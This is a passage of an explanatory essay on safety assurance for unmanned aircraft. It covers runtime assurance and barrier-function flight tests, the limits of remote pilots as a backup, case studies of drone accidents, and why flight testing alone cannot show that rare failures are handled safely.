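The best evidence that runtime assurance can save aircraft comes from crewed fighters. In May 2016, a student pilot flying an F-16 over Arizona lost consciousness in a turn at nearly 9 g. According to Hobbs and colleagues, the aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet (5,200 metres) to below 8,000 feet (2,400 metres) in less than ten seconds, while the instructor shouted over the radio for the student to recover. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) then rolled the wings level and pulled up, less than 3,000 feet (900 metres) above the ground.

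In this system, the pilot takes the place of the complex controller. The software simulates a recovery from the aircraft's current state and compares the path with a stored map of the terrain. If the path comes too close to the ground, the software carries out the recovery. The F-16 always uses the same manoeuvre, a roll to wings level followed by a 5 g pull-up, so engineers could check it in advance and pilots know what to expect.

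The timing came from a 1995 study in which pilots dived towards the ground and pulled up when they no longer felt comfortable. Engineers concluded from the results that a recovery would not annoy pilots if it started less than 1.5 seconds before the last possible moment. They had good reason to avoid false alarms, since one pilot said that a single unnecessary pull-up would probably lead pilots to turn the system off.

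Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits the system with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since September 2014, while Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* counts 12 saves and 13 pilots. For comparison, DefenceTalk reports that US Air Force F-16s had 34 ground-collision accidents between 1992 and 2004, with 24 deaths. The laboratory also claims the system can prevent 98 per cent of these deaths, but the laboratory helped develop it, and the individual saves are stronger evidence.

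In all these saves, the system stopped a pilot from flying a working aircraft into the ground. Its requirements put "do no harm" ahead of preventing collisions, and they forbid an automatic recovery if a subsystem it depends on has failed. Otherwise, according to Hobbs and colleagues, a faulty navigation unit could make the aircraft roll upside down and pull towards the ground. Withholding the recovery makes sense when a pilot is on board and probably conscious, but an unmanned aircraft that has lost its link would have nobody to fly it.

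### A pilot tries to break the limits

*Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (Singletary, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) describes tests of barrier functions on the X-62 VISTA, an F-16 that the US Air Force uses for experiments. The researchers believe these were the first such tests on a full-size fixed-wing aircraft. In 14 tests over five flights in September 2024, a pilot tried to exceed limits on g-force, altitude and position.

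The backup manoeuvre was a level 180-degree turn. The software simulated this turn from the aircraft's current state and calculated *h* from how close the turn would come to breaking a limit. It then mixed the pilot's command with the turn command, giving the turn more weight as *h* fell and full control when *h* reached zero. Mixing needs less computing power than searching for the safe command closest to the pilot's, but it can change the pilot's command more than necessary.

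The aircraft stayed within its altitude and position limits. In one test, it flew alongside the geofence for about 25 seconds while the pilot commanded hard rolls towards the fence and the software cancelled them. The g-force exceeded its limit by fractions of a g because the real controls responded in a more complicated way than in the model. Near the altitude limits, the aircraft bobbed up and down as control shifted between pilot and software. The researchers could have reduced this by giving the pilot less control, but they chose not to.

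Singletary and colleagues report a 100 per cent success rate, which is fair only if the small g-force violations don't count. Singletary heads 3Laws, a company that develops this kind of technology. The results are still impressive, because the pilot was trying to defeat the software. But the tests did not include a damaged aircraft, and the model treated the F-16 as a single point flying in still air. The tests are therefore good evidence that the method can handle bad commands, but little evidence of how it would cope with a mechanical fault such as a failing motor.

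In a previous test by the same team, the method stopped a quadcopter flying at over 100 kilometres per hour (28 metres per second) before it reached a geofence. The multirotor in the earlier example would need about 110 metres to stop from that speed, even with all its motors working.

### What ASTM F3269 asks for

Engineers who want to use runtime assurance on an unmanned aircraft can follow a published standard, F3269. The current edition is ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), which replaced a version from 2017. It covers any "complex function" that has not gone through the usual aviation checks, including learned software and ordinary commercial products. Around this function, the designer has to build four parts to the level of rigour that a safety assessment requires:

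- An input manager checks that incoming data are valid and consistent.
- A safety monitor detects behaviour that would take the aircraft out of a safe state.
- A switch passes on commands from exactly one source at a time.
- One or more recovery functions keep the aircraft within its limits, using only checked data.

The designer also has to measure every delay, from the sensor reading to the end of the recovery. In the geofence example, half a second of delay accounts for 10 of the 60 metres, so leaving it out would let the aircraft fly 10 metres past the fence. The recovery function's commands must be ready when the switch needs them, and the system must detect and handle failures of its own parts. WK043's switch to a computer still in ground mode would not have met these requirements.

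The most demanding requirement concerns what ASTM calls coverage. The designer must identify the conditions in which the monitor can detect trouble and those in which a recovery works, and the system may operate only where both are true. If engineers have shown that braking works with all motors healthy but have not analysed a damaged motor, an aircraft with a damaged motor is outside the coverage. ASTM treats operation there as beyond the scope of the standard.

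This rule is sensible for approving a design, but it does not help when an aircraft in flight meets conditions the analysis did not cover. A motor can fail at any time, so the designer has to include motor failure in the analysis or provide another response, such as a parachute.

### Does the complex part still need proof?

Supporters of runtime assurance sometimes argue that it removes the need to prove anything about the complex controller. The argument, as Hobbs and colleagues explain it, is that if the safety layer can correct every dangerous command, it doesn't matter where the command came from, and engineers can update the complex controller without checking the safety layer again. This would be a great advantage for learned software, which developers may retrain often.

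However, Hobbs and colleagues say that runtime assurance should add to confidence in the main controller, not replace it. ASTM likewise advises designers not to use it to make up for a poor complex function. Suppose, for example, that the complex controller gives a dangerous command once every 10 hours, and the safety layer fails to correct 1 in 1,000 of these commands. The aircraft would then have an accident once every 10,000 hours. If the controller gave a dangerous command only once every 1,000 hours, the same safety layer would allow one accident every million hours. Both figures assume that the controller and the safety layer fail independently, but a single bad sensor could make both fail.

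According to *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation* (2026), the mathematical guarantee of barrier functions also depends on the software knowing the aircraft's full state and having a correct model. On WK042, the software didn't know the full state because there was water in the airspeed probes, and a barrier function that used the same airspeed would have calculated the wrong *h*.

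Engineers usually allow for errors in the measured state by adding a margin. If the position may be wrong by 5 metres and the speed by 1 metre per second, they can set the monitor for the worst combination. Stopping from 21 metres per second takes about 66 metres, so the monitor should switch when the measured distance is 71 metres. This works only while the errors stay within those bounds. A satellite receiver error of 40 metres would still let the aircraft cross the fence.

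How software uses a worst-case estimate can matter as much as the estimate itself. *Runtime Safety Filtering for Learned Small UAS Separation Policies under GNSS Degradation* (2026) compares two ways of protecting small aircraft that use learned software to avoid one another when satellite navigation is poor. Both start from the same worst-case estimate of where the aircraft might be. Correcting the learned software's commands with a barrier function did not measurably improve safety, but giving the software the worst-case positions as input and letting it choose the commands cut near collisions by 90 per cent.

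According to the paper, this happened because the barrier function looked only one step ahead and overrode manoeuvres that the learned software had planned over several steps. A barrier function that looked further ahead might have done better. But the more successful method depends on the learned software responding well to danger, so engineers who choose it need evidence about that software, which runtime assurance was supposed to let them leave unproven.

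An incorrect model needs a different remedy: the designer could assume from the start that one motor is damaged and always begin braking 110 metres from the edge. In a square flying area 500 metres across, the aircraft could then fly at full speed in any direction within only 31 per cent of the area, down from 58 per cent. If the monitor then intervenes too often, the aircraft becomes less useful. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026), a review of safety methods for learned systems, recommends that tests report false alarms and successful recoveries as well as delays and margins.

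An adaptive model avoids this permanent drawback by estimating the aircraft's braking ability in flight. If it detects the damaged motor early, it can move the switching point from 60 to 110 metres. But the autopilot may mask the damage by sending more power to the weak motor, and the loss of braking may show up only when the aircraft brakes. If that first happens 60 metres from the fence, the new estimate comes too late. An occasional short braking test, well away from the fence, would reveal the problem sooner but would take some time and energy.

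Even with perfect data and a perfect model, a safety layer needs a recovery action that the aircraft can still perform. A multirotor that has lost all power cannot brake to a hover, and a fixed-wing aircraft with a jammed tail may be unable to turn. The safety layer can respond to these failures only if it has another option, such as a parachute.

Finally, the software protects only against dangers its designers have set limits for. During some of the VISTA flights, the aircraft lost speed rapidly while the software was enforcing its limits. Singletary and colleagues had not included a limit to prevent this, and suggest adding limits on pitch and on the angle at which the air meets the wing. But each new limit can conflict with the existing ones. On the VISTA, one level turn could keep the aircraft both behind the fence and within its altitude limits. If another aircraft had been in the path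 of that turn, the software would have needed a different manoeuvre.

### Safe steps into a dead end

The list of dangers must also include those that are still some way off. Suppose a multirotor has enough charge to fly for 20 minutes, including one minute to land. It flies out at an airspeed of 20 metres per second with a tailwind of 10, so it covers 30 metres of ground per second on the way out but only 10 on the way back. Each minute out therefore takes three minutes to fly back. To get home, the aircraft must turn back by 4 minutes and 45 seconds, when its battery is still about three-quarters full. A monitor that checks only for obstacles and the geofence would let it fly on and become stranded.

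Hovering also drains the battery, so braking to a hover does not solve this problem. In one spacecraft example, Hobbs and colleagues include remaining fuel in the state and require that it never run out. Designers of unmanned aircraft can do the same with battery charge, much as PX4's distance-aware return does. A state then counts as recoverable only if the aircraft can still reach a landing site.

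Tsai and Hariri (2026), in *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving*, tested how much difference such a requirement makes. They gave a simulated car faulty instructions that were safe from moment to moment but made it skip a checkpoint, enter a forbidden area or use up its fuel budget. Each method drove 108 runs:

| Method | Faults detected | Successful runs |
|---|---|---|
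| No safety layer | 0% | 44% |
| Simplex, checking only driving safety | 0% | 44% |
| Mission rules, checked at the present moment | 41% | 44% |
| Driving safety and mission rules, checked ahead | 59% | 73% |

Checking only for current violations of the mission rules detected many of the faults but did not raise the success rate, because by then it was often too late to complete the mission. Switching at 60 metres when the aircraft needs 110 has the same problem.

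Tsai and Hariri gave their own monitor the rules that defined success but left the Simplex version without them, so the comparison does not show that Simplex is a poor design. A Simplex monitor with the same rules and the same ability to look ahead might have done equally well. Tsai and Hariri's monitor still failed in 27 per cent of the runs. When it rejected an instruction, it slowed the car and kept it in its lane, which stopped the car from following a bad route but did not find it a better one.

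## Can a remote pilot be the last safeguard?

A safety layer can reject a bad instruction without having a better one. Designers often leave a person to find the alternative, because they cannot write rules for situations they have not foreseen. A pilot may notice a wedding party on the landing site or find a way round a broken part. The operator of the Tekever AR5, the twin-engined aircraft that flies from Lydd, relied in its safety case on the pilot to "detect erroneous actions by autopilot and perform the corrections needed", according to AAIB's *Tekever AR5 Evolution Mk 2, G-TEKV* (2021).

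To be the last safeguard, a remote pilot needs a working link, accurate information about what the aircraft is doing, a control that acts on the right function, practice, and enough time.

Distance delays a remote pilot's response. Many communications satellites orbit about 36,000 kilometres above the equator, so a signal relayed through one travels at least 72,000 kilometres between the ground and the aircraft, which takes about a quarter of a second. The pilot sees what the aircraft was doing a quarter of a second ago, and any correction takes another quarter of a second to arrive. An aircraft flying at 50 metres per second covers 25 metres in that half second, before counting the pilot's reaction time. Nobody could keep a multirotor level over such a link, so the autopilot has to do it, and the remote pilot is left with decisions that can wait for several seconds.

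### What automation leaves for people

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained why people are often badly placed to take over from automation. She wrote mainly about industrial plants, where operators watch an automatic process and step in if it goes wrong. She argued that designers automate because they regard people as unreliable, but leave people the tasks they do not know how to automate, which are usually the hardest.

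The operator then spends most of the time watching. Bainbridge cited research showing that even a highly motivated person can pay effective attention to a display for only about half an hour when very little happens on it. Skills also fade without use. An operator who suddenly takes over lacks the current picture of the process that comes from controlling it, and has to build one when there is least time.

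Suppose a pilot flies 500 hours a year and has to take over from a failing autopilot once in 1,000 hours. The pilot then faces an emergency every two years and recovers the aircraft nine times in ten, so there is one crash every 10,000 hours. Engineers then make the autopilot ten times as reliable. The pilot now faces an emergency once in 20 years and, with so little practice, recovers the aircraft only half the time. That gives one crash every 20,000 hours, so a tenfold improvement in the autopilot has only halved the crash rate. To get the full benefit, the operator would have to maintain the pilot's skill through training. Bainbridge's last irony is that the most successful automation may need the greatest investment in training people.

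Later experiments mostly support her claim about attention. In *Boredom and Distraction in Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Supervisory Control* (2013), Mary Cummings and colleagues had volunteers supervise simulated unmanned vehicles for four hours, with a task to do only every 10, 20 or 30 minutes. The volunteers were distracted almost half the time. But the second-best performer, who scored 1 per cent below the best, was distracted for almost a third of the session and did well by checking the display at intervals. Checking at the right times may matter more than watching constantly, but it is harder when a fault can appear at any moment.

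The evidence on skill is more mixed. Stephen Casner and colleagues, in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014), tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator with different amounts of automation. The pilots' hand-flying skills were mostly intact, even when they rarely practised them. They had more trouble keeping track of their position without a map display, deciding what to do next and recognising failed instruments. Almost all the work of remote pilots whose aircraft have no manual controls consists of mental tasks like these.

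### How quickly can someone take over?

In *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles* (2017), Alexander Eriksson and Neville Stanton asked 26 people in a driving simulator to take back control when the car prompted them, with no emergency. The drivers took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds. Those who had been reading a newspaper took longer, and their times varied more, than those who had been watching the road.

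Remote pilots might respond faster in an emergency, when they know it is urgent, or slower, because they cannot look out of a window or feel the aircraft move. Either way, designers have to plan for slow responses as well as average ones, and some failures leave too little time for even the fastest response.

When a police pilot's DJI Matrice 200-series drone lost a motor, the pilot had about five seconds before it hit the ground. Police Professional's *Crash warning issued over police drones* reports that the pilot shouted "Look out, move" in that time, which was probably the most useful thing left to do.

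The pilot of a police Matrice 300 had slightly longer to react on 1 June 2026. UKNIP (2026) reports that the aircraft, which weighed over 7 kilograms, was searching for suspects above West Bridgford in Nottinghamshire when the controller displayed an alert to land and check the sleeves that lock the motor arms. The aircraft was about 380 feet (116 metres) up and 355 metres away, and the pilot started to bring it back. Nine seconds after the first alert, the controller displayed a propulsion fault and an instruction to make a forced landing. The aircraft spun out of control and fell onto a residential street, but nobody was hurt.

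The aircraft would have had to fly at 39 metres per second to get back within nine seconds, which is faster than this type can go. If it had immediately started descending at 5 metres per second, it would have come down only 45 metres in that time and still fallen the other 71 metres into the street.

Faster software might not have helped either. When an arm folded on another Matrice 300 in Manchester in August 2021, the aircraft automatically began a three-rotor emergency landing from 63 metres. It still came down in a steep arc and was destroyed, according to Aviation Safety Network's *Accident DJI Matrice 300 RTK unreg., Tuesday 3 August 2021*.

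The effective safeguard for the West Bridgford aircraft was a check of its arm locks before take-off. DJI concluded that the rear right arm had not been correctly installed, and its locking collar had come off the thread. The pilot had unfolded the arms at the start of the shift, but the checklist did not require anyone to check the locks before each flight. The police operator now requires that check, and requires a second person to repeat it if one is available.

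### In control without knowing it

More time does not help a crew that misunderstands the situation. On 8 March 2016, a crew in Nevada regained control of an MQ-1B Predator, an older and smaller relative of the Reaper, but never realized it and lost the aircraft about 15 minutes later.

The Predator needs a command link to carry the crew's instructions up to the aircraft and a return link to bring its instrument readings down. The U.S. Air Force board that investigated the crash reconstructed what happened to each link.

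| Time (UTC) | What happened | What the crew believed |
|---|---|---|
| 14:54 | The pilot's workstation froze and both links failed | They had no control and no readings, which was true |
| 15:06 | The crew switched to the second workstation, and both links returned for 5 to 7 seconds | The aircraft was flying its automatic emergency route, which was true |
| Soon after | A satellite station cut the signal; when it came back, only the command link worked | Both links were dead and the aircraft was still on its emergency route |
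| 15:14 | The aircraft, now heading north-west, dropped below radar coverage | The same |
| About 15:21 | It hit the ground | The same |

The second workstation had been the sensor operator's. Its throttle lever had been controlling the camera's zoom and was pulled all the way back. Once the crew switched control to that workstation, the same lever position commanded idle power. The autopilot was holding a set airspeed, which it could do at idle only by descending.

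The aircraft was protected while the satellite station was cutting the signal, because a Predator flies its emergency route when it loses its command link. The instructor in the control room asked the station to restore the signal, and the aircraft then turned back towards the crew's last commanded heading.

The crew also had poor instructions. They had one checklist for a frozen workstation and another for a lost link, but neither covered both at once. They tried the lost-link checklist first but could not carry out its first step, switching off the command link, because the workstation was frozen. The other checklist did not tell them to match the throttle settings before they changed workstations. The board concluded that a clearer checklist would have led them to cut the signal, forcing the aircraft onto its emergency route.

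It was also unclear who was in charge. The pilot had 74 hours on the Predator, and the instructor had joined the flight unannounced. The pilot thought the instructor had taken over handling the emergency, while the instructor thought the pilot was still handling it.

Air Combat Command's *MQ-1B ACCIDENT INVESTIGATION RELEASED* attributes the crash partly to the crew's "misperception" of the control settings. More usefully for a designer, the board found that the crew had no reasonably discernible sign that their commands were still reaching the aircraft, so another crew could easily have made the same mistake. Five weeks earlier, a different crew had lost a Predator after a link failure led to "ill-informed control inputs" (Air Force Times, 2018).

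### When the safety pilot is part of the hazard

Three people in three places had controllers for the Phoenix Wings Orca that crashed near Coventry on 25 March 2025. A remote pilot flew it from an office some miles away, a pad manager launched it from a farm, and a safety pilot waited at the hospital where it was due to land. The safety pilot's job was to take manual control or end the flight in an emergency. The two pilots kept their switch settings matched by radio.

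On the sixth flight in a row, the safety pilot's switch was still at "disarm" when the aircraft took off. The manufacturer had designed the aircraft to ignore a disarm signal from a controller that came into range until the switch had moved to "arm" and back. But in November 2024 it added a filter with a 0.2-second delay to remove glitches in the safety pilot's signal. It did not repeat the test for an aircraft flying into range of a disarmed controller, and the filter defeated the protection. The AAIB (2025) found that the motors lost power almost as soon as the aircraft came into range.

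The 39-kilogram aircraft fell into woodland open to the public, about 250 metres from an outdoor activity centre. The operator had not realised that disarming in flight would also disable the parachute. This was in the manual, but it was not emphasised in red as the switch instructions were.

According to the manufacturer, operators in eight countries fly the Orca, and only this one used a safety pilot. The manufacturer considered the role unnecessary and thought it complicated the system. Its software had just failed, so it had an interest in blaming the role, but it was partly right, because there would have been no disarm signal without the second controller. The operator has since added a check that both controllers have matching settings, and is reviewing whether to keep the role.

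### WK050 was already climbing away

A safety pilot's deliberate intervention can also make things worse. Watchkeeper WK050 crashed at Aberporth on 13 June 2018 after its pilot cut the engine. The Ministry of Defence (2019) released the investigation report after a freedom of information request, but redacted some passages to protect relations with allies and a contractor's commercial interests.

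According to Forces News' *Military Drone Crashed Into A Tree In Wales, MOD Report Reveals*, the aircraft touched down beyond its planned point and the computer failed to register the landing. This was the opposite of the error that destroyed WK031 and WK006. Near the end of the runway, the computer aborted the landing, and the aircraft powered up and climbed away. The pilot cut the engine when the aircraft was 12 metres up. It glided over a road and hit a tree 900 metres past the intended landing point.

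The intervention did not help. The report concluded that "the pressing of the engine cut was the cause of the accident", as UAS Vision's *Report Reveals Watchkeeper Crashed into Tree near Aberporth* quotes it. Left alone, the aircraft would have completed its climb, and the crew could have commanded another approach. (Forces News prints this as what would have happened if the crew *had* taken control, which makes sense only with a missing "not".)

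Neither article gives the pilot's reasons, but UAS Vision adds that the aircraft had veered to the right after landing. Cutting the engine is a sensible response to an aircraft that is running off the runway, but a few seconds later it removed the power this one needed to climb. If the situation changes before a pilot acts, a correct decision can lead to the wrong action.

Like WK050's pilot, the pilot of a DJI M30T overrode a working fallback. In December 2025, the aircraft was searching for a missing person at night in Durham when its battery ran low and it began an automatic return. The pilot cancelled the return and flew the aircraft manually, and it then had a collision, according to an AAIB entry based on the operator's report. The pilot may have had a good reason, since finding the person could have mattered more than protecting the aircraft.

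### Seventeen seconds at Lydd

People also save aircraft. On 29 December 2020, an AR5 registered as G-TEKV was circling at about 600 feet (180 metres) before landing at Lydd when both engines stopped. They could not restart in flight because the AR5 needs an external starter on the ground.

The safety case for double engine failure relied on the pilot in the ground station watching the engine readings. But nobody there reported seeing or hearing an alarm. The screen showed the engine speeds as plain figures that did not change colour when they were abnormal. The crew first noticed that the aircraft was off its expected track, then that it was low, and then that both engine speeds read zero.

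A safety pilot standing beside the runway saw the aircraft's nose drop more than usual and realised that he could no longer hear the engines. He tried the throttles and got no response, so he took control and landed the aircraft without damage. The AAIB timed his first steering input at 17 seconds after the engines received the command to stop. Eleven seconds later he switched to a mode in which he set the aircraft's tilt while the autopilot kept it stable. The commander in the ground station did not know that he had taken control and was still giving instructions for him to do so.

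He had advantages that many remote pilots lack. His radio link was direct, his controls acted on the functions that still worked, and he had long experience with large model aircraft. The aircraft could also glide. If it sank at 2 metres per second, it took about 90 seconds to reach the ground from that height.

The false command probably came from a data error in the onboard electronics that carried the safety pilot's signals to the autopilot. The autopilot read 50 values a second from the ignition channel, and a single value above a threshold, which one wrong bit could produce, was enough to stop both engines. As with the Orca, the equipment provided for the safety pilot created a new way to lose power, but here the safety pilot also noticed the problem.

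G-TEKV is only a partial example of a person handling the unforeseen, because the operator had already listed double engine failure as a danger. G-TEKG is a better example, because its crew restored control with a battery unit from a neighbouring ground station. Neither case shows how often pilots succeed. Investigations usually follow crashes, and a pilot who corrects a small problem in time may never report it. Automatic recoveries go unrecorded for the same reason, so accident files cannot show whether people or software save more aircraft.

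### Better displays, practice and limits

Several investigations led to changes in what pilots see. Tekever altered the ground station software after G-TEKV's engine failure, and the operator of the aircraft lost over Salisbury Plain added a clear alert for navigation faults. After a police drone crashed in 2020, the AAIB recommended that DJI amend its wind warnings and explain in the manual what happens if a battery partly disconnects (DroneDJ, 2022). These changes address real gaps, but the accidents are evidence only that the old displays were poor. Testing whether the new ones are better would require comparing how crews respond to both versions in a simulator.

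Without a return link, the Predator's ground station could not show where the aircraft was heading, but it could have shown that its transmitter was on and sending a command for idle power. Designers could also have made the aircraft stay on its emergency route until both links worked, but then a crew that had lost only the return link could not have steered it away from danger.

Giving a remote crew more information can make it harder for them to understand what is happening. In *UK safety watchdog highlights Watchkeeper UAV shortfalls*, Ripley reports that Richard Felton of the Defence Safety Authority also criticised Thales and the Ministry of Defence for giving Watchkeeper crews "a disproportionate level of complexity" and for using simulation too little. The Morning Star reports the further criticism that most of the crews were non-commissioned officers selected to a lower standard than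 pilots of crewed aircraft, although the information they were given would have challenged the best of those pilots. Their manual was over three times as long as the one for the Army's Wildcat helicopter, and still "not good enough".

A realistic simulator would let crews practise emergencies that are too rare or too dangerous to encounter in flight. Practising on the real aircraft risks a crash. In August 2025, a pilot at Llanbedr in Wales watched an Ultra Mk2 fly circuits automatically, then took over to get used to flying it by hand. According to the AAIB, the left wing dropped on the second approach and the aircraft spiralled into the ground.

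Casner and colleagues' results suggest that simulator sessions should focus on recognising failures and working out what the aircraft is doing. Crews could also practise handling two emergencies at once. In a single session with a frozen workstation and a lost link, the Predator crew, or whoever wrote their checklists, would have found that the first step was impossible. But as Bainbridge pointed out, people can't simulate a fault that nobody has thought of, so crews also need general methods for working through unfamiliar problems.

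The remaining remedy is to rely on remote control in fewer places. In *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability*, Brettin, Salem and colleagues (2026) propose allowing remote driving of cars only where the car can bring itself to an acceptable stop if the link fails. Companies usually decide where these cars may go by the quality of the mobile network, but Brettin and colleagues argue that it is almost impossible to guarantee a link reliable enough for safety.

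Their example is a self-driving car that reaches roadworks it cannot handle and calls a remote driver. If the link drops halfway through, the car is left in conditions its own software was not designed for. Braking in a straight line may not be enough, because some of the same researchers found in an earlier simulation that this could be unsafe on a city street with another vehicle close behind. The car therefore needs a separate system that can find a safe way to stop among the roadworks, even though it cannot drive through them.

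The same rule would let a remote pilot guide an unmanned aircraft under a bridge, where satellite navigation is poor, only if the aircraft could land or back out safely without the pilot. Brettin and colleagues demonstrate the rule on an example but have not tested it in traffic. The rule would also often forbid remote piloting where operators most want it, because the aircraft cannot get to safety on its own there.

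## How much evidence would show that rare failures are handled safely?

Allowing remote piloting only where the aircraft can save itself requires evidence that it can. Even a long record of flights without accidents proves little about rare events.

### Three divided by *N*

If an aircraft fails at random, λ times an hour on average, its chance of flying *N* hours without a failure is e^(−λ*N*). After *N* hours without a failure, the 95 per cent upper limit on the failure rate is the value of λ that makes this chance 5 per cent. Setting e^(−λ*N*) to 0.05 gives λ*N* ≈ 3, so the limit is about 3/*N*. A thousand hours without a failure therefore show only, with 95 per cent confidence, that the aircraft fails less than once every 333 hours on average.

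Showing a failure rate of one in a million hours takes 3 million failure-free hours. A hundred aircraft that each fly eight hours a day log 292,000 hours a year, so they would need about ten years. The table applies the same calculation to the certification scale that Patchett and colleagues describe for crewed aircraft.

| Severity of the failure | Must happen less than once in | Failure-free hours needed | Time for 100 aircraft |
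|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | 1,000 hours | 3,000 | 4 days |
| Major | 100,000 hours | 300,000 | 1 year |
| Hazardous | 10 million hours | 30 million | 103 years |
| Catastrophic | 1 billion hours | 3 billion | About 10,000 years |

A single failure during the test raises the 3 in the formula to 4.7, so the ten-year test becomes a 16-year one. Good aircraft will often fail the test. An aircraft that fails once in 2 million hours, half the target rate of once in a million, has only a 22 per cent chance of flying 3 million hours without a failure. To have a 95 per cent chance, it would have to be 58 times better than the target.

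The formula also holds only if future flights are like past ones. According to the AAIB, the five uneventful flights before the Phoenix Wings Orca's crash did not reveal its software bug, and its operator was already preparing to demonstrate flights beyond the pilot's sight.

Calculating an accident rate requires the number of accidents and the number of flights or hours flown. The AAIB lists individual minor accidents in Britain, but not the total flying needed to calculate a rate. ExecutiveGov's *FAA Expands BEYOND Program to Advance Drone Operations* describes a trial programme run by the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). It reports more than 70,000 flights in the first phase, including over 48,000 beyond the pilot's sight, but doesn't give the number of accidents. Even if none of those 48,000 flights had ended in an accident, they would show only that the rate was probably below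 one in 16,000 flights.

### Butler and Finelli's argument

In 1993, NASA engineers Butler and Finelli argued in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* that nobody could measure the reliability of such software by testing it. They considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. Such a system runs for about 10 billion hours on average before it fails. Testers running 10,000 copies at once would wait about 114 years for the first failure. If they ran ten copies, which Butler and Finelli thought was usually the most they could afford, they would wait about 114,000 years.

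Software can have a failure rate even though it does not wear out and either handles an input correctly or doesn't, because the inputs that expose its bugs arrive unpredictably. If a program receives *K* inputs an hour and each has a small probability *p* of exposing a bug, the chance of a failure within *t* hours is 1 − e^(−*Kpt*), the same form as for a part that breaks at random.

Developers normally fix bugs as they find them, and a "reliability growth model" uses the history of fixes to predict the program's reliability. Butler and Finelli applied such a model to six programs from an earlier experiment. In the first program, the chance of failure per input fell from 98 per cent after one fix to under 0.08 per cent after six. If the trend continued, the developers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target. At ten inputs a second, the last of those bugs would take about 340,000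 years to cause a failure.

Testing faster than real time helps only with systems that receive inputs infrequently. Butler and Finelli calculated that if a program receives one input a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, testers could reach the same target in 1.3 years. They set this case aside because flight control software receives ten or more inputs a second.

Their argument is about measuring reliability, so a program may already be reliable enough even if nobody can prove it by testing.

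### Starting from what engineers already know

One reply is that engineers always start with some evidence. They know how the team worked, how similar aircraft have performed and which faults reviewers have removed. Bayesian statistics lets them combine this prior evidence with results from flying hours.

Suppose engineers are 90 per cent sure that an aircraft crashes only once in 10 million hours, but think there is a 10 per cent chance that a hidden flaw makes it crash once in 10,000 hours. After 30,000 hours without a crash, the chance of the flaw drops to about 0.6 per cent. The average crash rate, weighted by the two probabilities, is then about one in 1.5 million hours. This meets the target of one in a million hours with about a hundredth of the flying needed if the engineers relied on flight testing alone.

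If they had been only 50 per cent sure at the start, the same 30,000 hours would leave a 5 per cent chance of the flaw and an average rate of about one crash in 200,000 hours. The conclusion differs by a factor of seven even though the flights are the same. The method is sound, but its result depends heavily on the opening estimate, and engineers seldom have enough similar aircraft to justify a precise one. Littlewood concludes in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* that the levels of reliability anyone can justify scientifically are "relatively modest".

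### Causing failures on purpose

A fallback action resembles Butler and Finelli's slow program because the aircraft needs it only after a fault. Engineers can therefore use fault injection to test it far more often than natural faults would trigger it. They stop a motor, feed the autopilot a false position or corrupt a value in its memory, and watch how the aircraft responds.

If an aircraft suffers a dangerous fault once in 1,000 hours and mishandles one such fault in 1,000, it has an accident once in a million hours. Engineers can check the two rates separately. Flying 3,000 hours without a dangerous fault would support the fault rate, and handling 3,000 faults in a row safely would support the mishandling rate. If engineers injected a fault every ten minutes, the second test would take 500 hours, much of it on a test bench.

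Fault injection might have saved Watchkeeper WK043, whose spare computer was unusable on 31 per cent of recorded flights. If engineers had deliberately switched to the spare on ten different days, they would have had about a 98 per cent chance of finding it in the wrong mode at least once, assuming the days were independent.

The 3,000 injected faults have to resemble the ones that will occur in service, in the right proportions. A motor that stops cleanly in calm air is easier to deal with than one that surges during a climb on a weak battery. Engineers also can't inject a fault they haven't thought of. WK006 crashed without any fault to inject, so to test for that crash they would have had to simulate cloud under its lasers.

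### An update at White Waltham

Flying hours are evidence only about the version of the aircraft that flew them. If the fleet of 100 gets new software every three months, each version flies 73,000 hours, enough to show a failure rate below about one in 24,000 hours. Engineers can count hours flown by earlier versions only if they can show that the update did not change the relevant behaviour. This is hard because a small change can have distant effects, as the 0.2-second filter in the Orca's software did. After a similar accident, reviewers at CHIRP, a British programme for confidential safety reporting, suggested that the manufacturer do more regression testing, which means repeating old tests after each change.

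On 2 April 2024, a team took a Malloy T005, a four-propeller aircraft still in development and weighing up to 4.5 kilograms, to White Waltham Airfield in Berkshire to validate a software update. The update was meant to let the aircraft track and follow objects by camera in its automatic mode. According to the AAIB (2025), interference from extra processing hardware on the frame stopped the aircraft from receiving satellite navigation signals. Without a position, it could not use its geofence.

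The pilot at first intended to cancel, but then learned that a colleague had flown a T005 there without a geofence and that the rules for this category of flight did not require one. The team also had more than one way to trigger flight termination and had tested it on the ground, so he went ahead. The one earlier flight provided almost no evidence about the update. By the 3/*N* rule, even 30 uneventful flights would be consistent with an accident rate as high as one in ten.

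A short flight in three other modes went well. When the pilot selected automatic mode on the next flight, the aircraft climbed and veered left. He tried to end the flight from his main controller, but in automatic mode the T005 did not respond to termination commands from that controller. He did not know this, and none of the operator's other aircraft worked this way. He ended the flight with his backup controller about ten seconds after the throttle had surged. The aircraft hit two parked, unoccupied aeroplanes and came to rest 230 metres from its launch point, about 50 metres outside the operator's usual geofence there.

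The operator had tested the update in simulation, but the flight model came from an off-the-shelf aircraft that had less power for its weight than the T005 and responded more slowly to the throttle. On the real T005, the software commanded too much thrust. It also let the aircraft roll to 60 degrees, twice the limit on the larger T150. The developers had not filled in a change form for the update because they thought the form for the original automatic mode covered it. A new form would have prompted other people to look for risks. The operator now puts its simulators through the same change process as its aircraft.

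CHIRP's *Software Coding?* adds that the pilot should first have switched automatic mode off again, which would also have let the main controller terminate the flight. CHIRP's board also disputes the AAIB's description of the flying area as at least 150 metres from any building, and believes it was closer.

CHIRP also cites a 2025 safety notice that recommends a test flight after any software update. This is good advice. The White Waltham flight was such a test, and it exposed the bad update, but it needed enough empty ground around it to do so without causing harm.

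### Simulation, proof and process

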